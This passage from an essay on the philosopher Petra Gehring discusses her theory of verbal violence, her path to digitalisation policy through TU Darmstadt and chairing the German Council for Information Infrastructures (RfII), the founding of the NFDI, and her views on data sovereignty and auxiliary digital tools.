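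They also tell of a Jewish girl whom Allied soldiers freed from a concentration camp. When the soldiers asked her name, she answered with the antisemitic insult that others had called her and that she had taken as her own name. Injuries of this kind presumably build up over months or years, and a theory of the single blow can't explain much about them.

In their later introduction to *Philosophien sprachlicher Gewalt*, Herrmann and Kuch (2010) warn against trusting the phrase "like a slap in the face". They think it is right to treat verbal violence as violence, but that the vocabulary of bodily injury misses how it works. Their named opponent is Jan Philipp Reemtsma, who held that psychological violence consists in the threat of being reduced to one's body. The criticism applies to Gehring only in part, because she does not trace hurtful words back to a threatened or remembered beating.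 Herrmann and Kuch also concede that verbal violence always involves the body. People who are ashamed blush, lower their eyes or find that they cannot move.

The thesis also raises a problem of its own. If the listener need not understand the words, it is unclear why the effect should be attributed to language rather than just to the voice. People flinch at a scream in an unknown language, but they also flinch at a slammed door. Gehring would not accept the choice between voice and language, since she is interested in the points where singing, roaring and speaking turn into one another. A pressure that "exceeds" the meaning of words also presupposes that they have a meaning. On this reading, bodily force adds to understanding without replacing it, which makes the thesis more plausible but less radical.

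Gehring's account still explains little about quiet cruelty. Herrmann and Kuch quote a German housewife who praises her cleaner as clean and tidy, "although she is Turkish". She doesn't need to raise her voice, because the insult lies in the word "although", and it hurts only people who understand it.

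## How did a Foucault scholar come to digitalisation and science policy?

Gehring has explained in several texts why scholars should care about digital research, but she says little in them about how she came to it herself. Her positions and their dates suggest two routes, one through joint projects at TU Darmstadt and the other through advising governments. A period in the university's leadership probably connects them.

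### Joint research at a technical university

According to TU Darmstadt, Gehring was spokesperson of two Research Training Groups, "Technification and Society" until 2006 and "Topology of Technology" until 2015. Research Training Groups are doctoral programmes funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main funder of academic research. Several professors run each group, and their doctoral students write separate dissertations on a common theme. In the humanities, "topology" usually refers to how places and things lie in relation to one another.

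Neither title mentions computers. They became part of Gehring's work through a training group on e-learning, in which she was a principal investigator until 2010, and a doctoral programme called "Knowledge Discovery in Scientific Literature". Computer scientists use "knowledge discovery" to mean finding patterns in large collections of data, in this case scholarly publications.

Other projects on the list have no obvious link to digital technology. Gehring worked on a Hessian project about the "intrinsic logic" of cities and, until 2024, in a training group at Saarbrücken on European dream cultures, a subject close to that of her 2008 book on dream and reality. Since 2023 she has been a principal investigator in a group on standards of governance. Her record looks more like a habit of joining group projects than a plan to become an expert on digital technology.

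Gehring gave a lecture on this way of working on 18 June 2014. According to the summary in TU Darmstadt's *Gehring, Petra*, philosophers traditionally work alone, and at a technical university they have to ask what joint research can offer them and where its limits lie. This comes closest to explaining the first route, though someone other than Gehring may have written the summary. The same reasoning would apply to any philosopher in Darmstadt, and it doesn't explain why Gehring went on to advise ministries.

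Her current research includes digital metaphor analysis, and the 2019 article she co-wrote on the Arab Spring seems to be part of this work. A computer can search far more text than a person can read, but metaphors are hard to search for. The word "stream" in a newspaper may refer to a river or to data, so a researcher still has to decide which uses are figurative and check what the software finds.

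### Appointment to the council

From 2009 to 2013 Gehring was the university's vice-president for scientific infrastructure and interdisciplinarity (Forum interdisziplinäre Forschung, 2014). Her responsibilities included the Forum interdisziplinäre Forschung, which supports joint projects between subjects. The university had started it in December 2008 under the motto "from the centre to the network".

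In 2014, the year after Gehring left that post, she joined the newly founded RfII. The Gemeinsame Wissenschaftskonferenz (GWK), in which the federal and state governments coordinate their research funding, had set up the council and chose its members. As a philosopher who had just spent four years in charge of scientific infrastructure at a technical university, Gehring was probably a natural candidate to advise on information infrastructures, though this is an inference from job titles and dates. Gehring and Brünger-Weilandt (2022) don't mention the vice-presidency in *NFDI – wie sie wurde, was sie ist* ("how it became what it is"), their published conversation about the council's best-known proposal. Sabine Brünger-Weilandt directs FIZ Karlsruhe, an institute for information infrastructure, and was the council's first deputy chair.

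The GWK appoints the RfII's 24 unpaid members as individuals. They come from institutions that run information infrastructures, the researchers who use them, public life and the science ministries. The members RfII (2022) listed for the period up to 2026 included a state data protection commissioner, an astronomer, people from the software companies SAP and Software AG, and four ministry officials. The GWK seems to maintain a balance between these groups. In 2023 it replaced one official of the federal research ministry with another and one law professor with another, as the council announced in *Bettina Klingbeil (BMBF) und Anne Lauber-Rönsberg (TU Dresden) neue Mitglieder* (2023).

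The federal government and the states each pay half of the council's costs, which came to 924,405 euros in 2025, according to its lobby register entry (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). The council has been in the register since March 2026 because it comments on bills about digitalisation, data and artificial intelligence that affect research. In February 2026, for example, it sent the research ministry comments on a draft law about researchers' access to data held by public bodies. Ministries fund the council, have officials on it and receive its advice. This probably helps its recommendations get adopted, but it also makes the council much closer to government than an outside critic would be.

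Gehring became deputy chair of the RfII in 2016 and chair in 2017. On 25 March 2025 the members confirmed her as chair for one more year, with Barbara Helwing and Lars Bernard as deputies (RfII 2025). By November 2026 Helwing, an archaeologist from the Vorderasiatisches Museum in Berlin, was chair (RfII, *Von der „Datenpublikation" zum gestalteten Datenzugang*, 2026). The change probably came after Gehring's term ended in spring 2026 and may have coincided with the council's new mandate, which runs until October 2030 according to a job advertisement for its office (Politjobs 2026).

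### How the proposal became the NFDI

The Nationale Forschungsdateninfrastruktur (NFDI) is a network in which researchers and data specialists organise research data for whole fields. Planning for it began before Gehring was involved, when the GWK asked the Leibniz Association, a group of research institutes, in 2009 for an overall plan for Germany's information infrastructure. More than 130 people worked on the plan, and their 2011 recommendations included setting up the council that became the RfII.

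The Science Council, which advises governments on universities and research, took up this idea in 2012. It also distinguished six forms of research that cut across subjects, including experimenting, simulating, observing and interpreting. Gehring says the RfII always regarded this distinction as decisive for the NFDI. A linguist may run experiments while a literary scholar in the same department interprets novels, so they need different data services.

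When the new council began its review in early 2015, the members agreed to start with research data. They also had to define some basic terms. At the European level, "infrastructure" had mainly meant technology and hardware, or "Blech" (sheet metal), as Brünger-Weilandt puts it. Gehring reports that the council firmly moved away from this meaning, because it made little sense to pay for computers on a greenfield site and then wait for someone to use them. The members also defined "data" broadly, to include texts, program code and metadata (descriptions that make other data findable).

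They wrote their paper, *Leistung aus Vielfalt* ("performance from diversity"), in about half a year and presented it to the GWK in May 2016. The first of its 13 recommendations was to find permanent funding for digital services that had proved useful. Gehring calls the existing practice "Projektitis", in which funders repeatedly pay for start-ups and get small, short-lived solutions that duplicate one another. The second recommendation was the NFDI. Gehring stresses that it was meant to set standards and help researchers organise themselves, and never to be a central container for data.

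The federal government and the states then negotiated. To show what demand to expect, the council sorted research communities into three types named after animals. Elephants stood for research that processes enormous quantities of data, kangaroos for varied collections that many people share over a long time, and ants for large numbers of small, fast-changing data products. Meanwhile, the GWK allowed the council to explain the plan in public before its final approval.

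On 26 November 2018 the GWK approved the agreement. It provided up to 90 million euros a year until 2028 for as many as 30 consortia, with the federal government paying 90 per cent. The DFG organised the selection. Gehring praises its procedure, in which applicants made their plans public from the start to learn from one another, but concedes that tasks common to all consortia were causing some friction. The NFDI became a registered association in October 2020 and had 19 consortia by 2022.

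Gehring was one of two dozen members when the council began work on the proposal, and she chaired it during most of the negotiations. Her role in turning the plan into an agreement is therefore clearer than her role in devising it.

The conversation is an insiders' account, and Gehring says at the start that it is deliberately a little subjective. Both speakers had helped design the NFDI, and Brünger-Weilandt's institute, together with the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, had won the contract to build up its head office. They recall that officials hesitated at first and asked many questions, but don't say what the doubts were.

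More recent judgements are also favourable. KonsortSWD's *RatSWD Statement on the Development of the NFDI* (2026) reports that both the Science Council and the RfII recommended making the NFDI permanent. The RfII was assessing its own idea, so the Science Council's agreement counts for more. GWK's *Bund-Länder-Vereinbarung zur Förderung der Nationalen Forschungsdateninfrastruktur (NFDI)* (2026) shows that officials had a new funding agreement in draft by May 2026.

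### Research data and data sovereignty

Gehring made her own case for the policy in *Viele Fronten* ("many fronts"), a September 2018 article for the university magazine *Forschung & Lehre*. She admits that research data management sounds as dull as dry bread, like a service that specialists should run quietly in the background. But she argues that digital technology has removed the boundary between research and such services. Digital data can't be separated from the programs that process them, and archivists can preserve them only by repeatedly translating them for new machines. Because no two computers or datasets are quite the same, even repeating an analysis to check it becomes difficult. Technical choices can therefore determine what counts as a result, so researchers can't simply leave them to others.

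She wants data of the highest quality that other researchers can reuse widely. She also wants "data sovereignty for research", by which she means that researchers should have the technical and legal means to share data for research as freely as possible. In other contexts, the German word *Datensouveränität* refers to a person's control over their own data.

Gehring's main opponents are software companies and large publishers. She accuses them of a creeping expropriation of public science, because they collect researchers' work through free storage, publishing and networking services and use it commercially. She cites Microsoft's purchase of GitHub, a platform on which researchers share programs, and the expensive licences of publishers such as Elsevier. Her less familiar examples are better. In one, a laboratory buys a measuring device that stores its readings in the manufacturer's cloud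 and processes them with secret software, so the scientists can't fully check their own results.

She also objects to policymakers who think that investing in clever software is enough. If data are the new oil, she writes, scientists can't work with crude. They need refineries and supply networks, and nobody wants an OPEC for data. A guest article on the NFDI for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine*, which TU Darmstadt mentions on its page about research infrastructures, compares data to water instead. It is titled "Ein Flussbett für die Datenströme" (a riverbed for the data streams), though the newspaper may have written the headline.

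Data that any researcher can download are usually open to companies too. Gehring notices this problem, since she mentions that open access to publications has had unwanted commercial effects, but she doesn't explain how to share data freely and still keep control of them. One possible answer is data trusteeship, one of her current research topics, in which a neutral party manages access on behalf of those who supply the data. The council returned to the problem under Helwing, in a paper announced in November 2026. The council recommends considering graded or controlled access, and wants scientists to make better use of the commercial value of their own data products.

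RelBib's catalogue entry *Gehring, Petra 1961-* also lists the volume *Datensouveränität: Positionen zur Debatte* among her newer titles. The subtitle, "positions in the debate", suggests a collection of different views on data sovereignty more than a single thesis.

### Auxiliary digitality

Gehring works on digital infrastructure but is sceptical about much of what her colleagues in the humanities do with it. In *Warum spricht viel für – und was wäre – auxiliäre Digitalität?*, Gehring (2024) argues for an "auxiliary" use of digital tools. The word alludes to the auxiliary sciences, such as the study of old handwriting, which help historians without determining their research questions. Digital tools are auxiliary if they let scholars meet their existing standards of method better, faster, more precisely or more fully. They don't have to bring a new methodology, let alone a new discipline.

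Gehring directs this against the digital humanities, or at least their avant-garde. In her view, researchers there announced first a media revolution and then a revolution in method, and they keep moving on to the next technology before working out what, say, "digital source criticism" would be. They start with a tool and then look for a question, when they should start with the question. Statistics on texts as bags of words may interest a linguist, but she thinks they are of almost no use to someone who works by reading. She adds that hardly anyone uses the elaborate digital editions of the great classics, though she bases this on what she has heard and gives no figures.

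Gehring thinks part of the trouble is that nobody yet understands the digital very well. People have pictured it as a calculating machine, a medium, a network and most recently a chatbot, always following whatever was new on the market. Basic terms such as "information", "code" and "data" don't fit together. She therefore calls for a philosophy of science for digital procedures, which would allow philosophers to make demands on the tools instead of just testing other people's software.

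Her own wishes are modest. She would like better search tools that reach remote sources, ideally without tracking the searcher. She thinks philosophers could record and transcribe far more of their conversations, since so much of their work is talking. She also wants ways for people to write together online without identifying themselves individually. This last wish is the most political, because she would like researchers to be able to evade systems that record each activity as somebody's "performance", including ORCID, the widely used identification number for authors.

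Two years earlier, Gehring had said that infrastructures and research are ultimately one, which seems to leave little room for mere auxiliaries. The two positions are compatible if both mean that researchers' questions should shape the tools. Her standard is a more serious problem, because someone who judges a tool only by how well it serves existing methods may overlook questions that nobody could ask before. Tracing one metaphor through a million newspaper pages could answer such a question, and it is close to her own digital metaphor analysis. Gehring could reply that this is still conceptual history, done with better search tools.

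### ZEVEDI and statements on AI

Gehring had chaired the RfII for about three years when she became scientific director of ZEVEDI, the Hessian centre, in April 2020, so the post in Hesse can't explain how she came to the national one. She hosts the centre's podcast, *Digitalgespräch* ("digital conversation"), with Marlene Görger, a physicist and philosopher. The podcast fits her view that philosophers make too little use of recorded speech, although she doesn't mention the podcast in the essay.

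In her own articles she discusses AI only in passing. In 2018 she wrote that AI would achieve nothing without good data, and that even clever programs produce only a muddle if the data are wrong. This was too strong as a general claim, because developers have since built very capable language models from text of uneven quality. It is more convincing for scientific measurements, where a wrongly labelled unit can spoil an analysis without anyone noticing. In the 2024 essay she remarks that everyone is talking about generative AI and prompting, and predicts that philologists will soon study texts produced by computers interacting with each other. She says she doesn't need an AI assistant to summarise texts for her.

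The council has also taken joint positions on AI, which are not necessarily her own. In July 2025, while she was chair, it called for AI, high-performance computing and research software to work together better, according to Netzwerk Universitätsmedizin's *RfII publishes position paper on the future of scientific information infrastructures*. The council now plans to set up a working group on AI in early 2027, with Helwing as chair.
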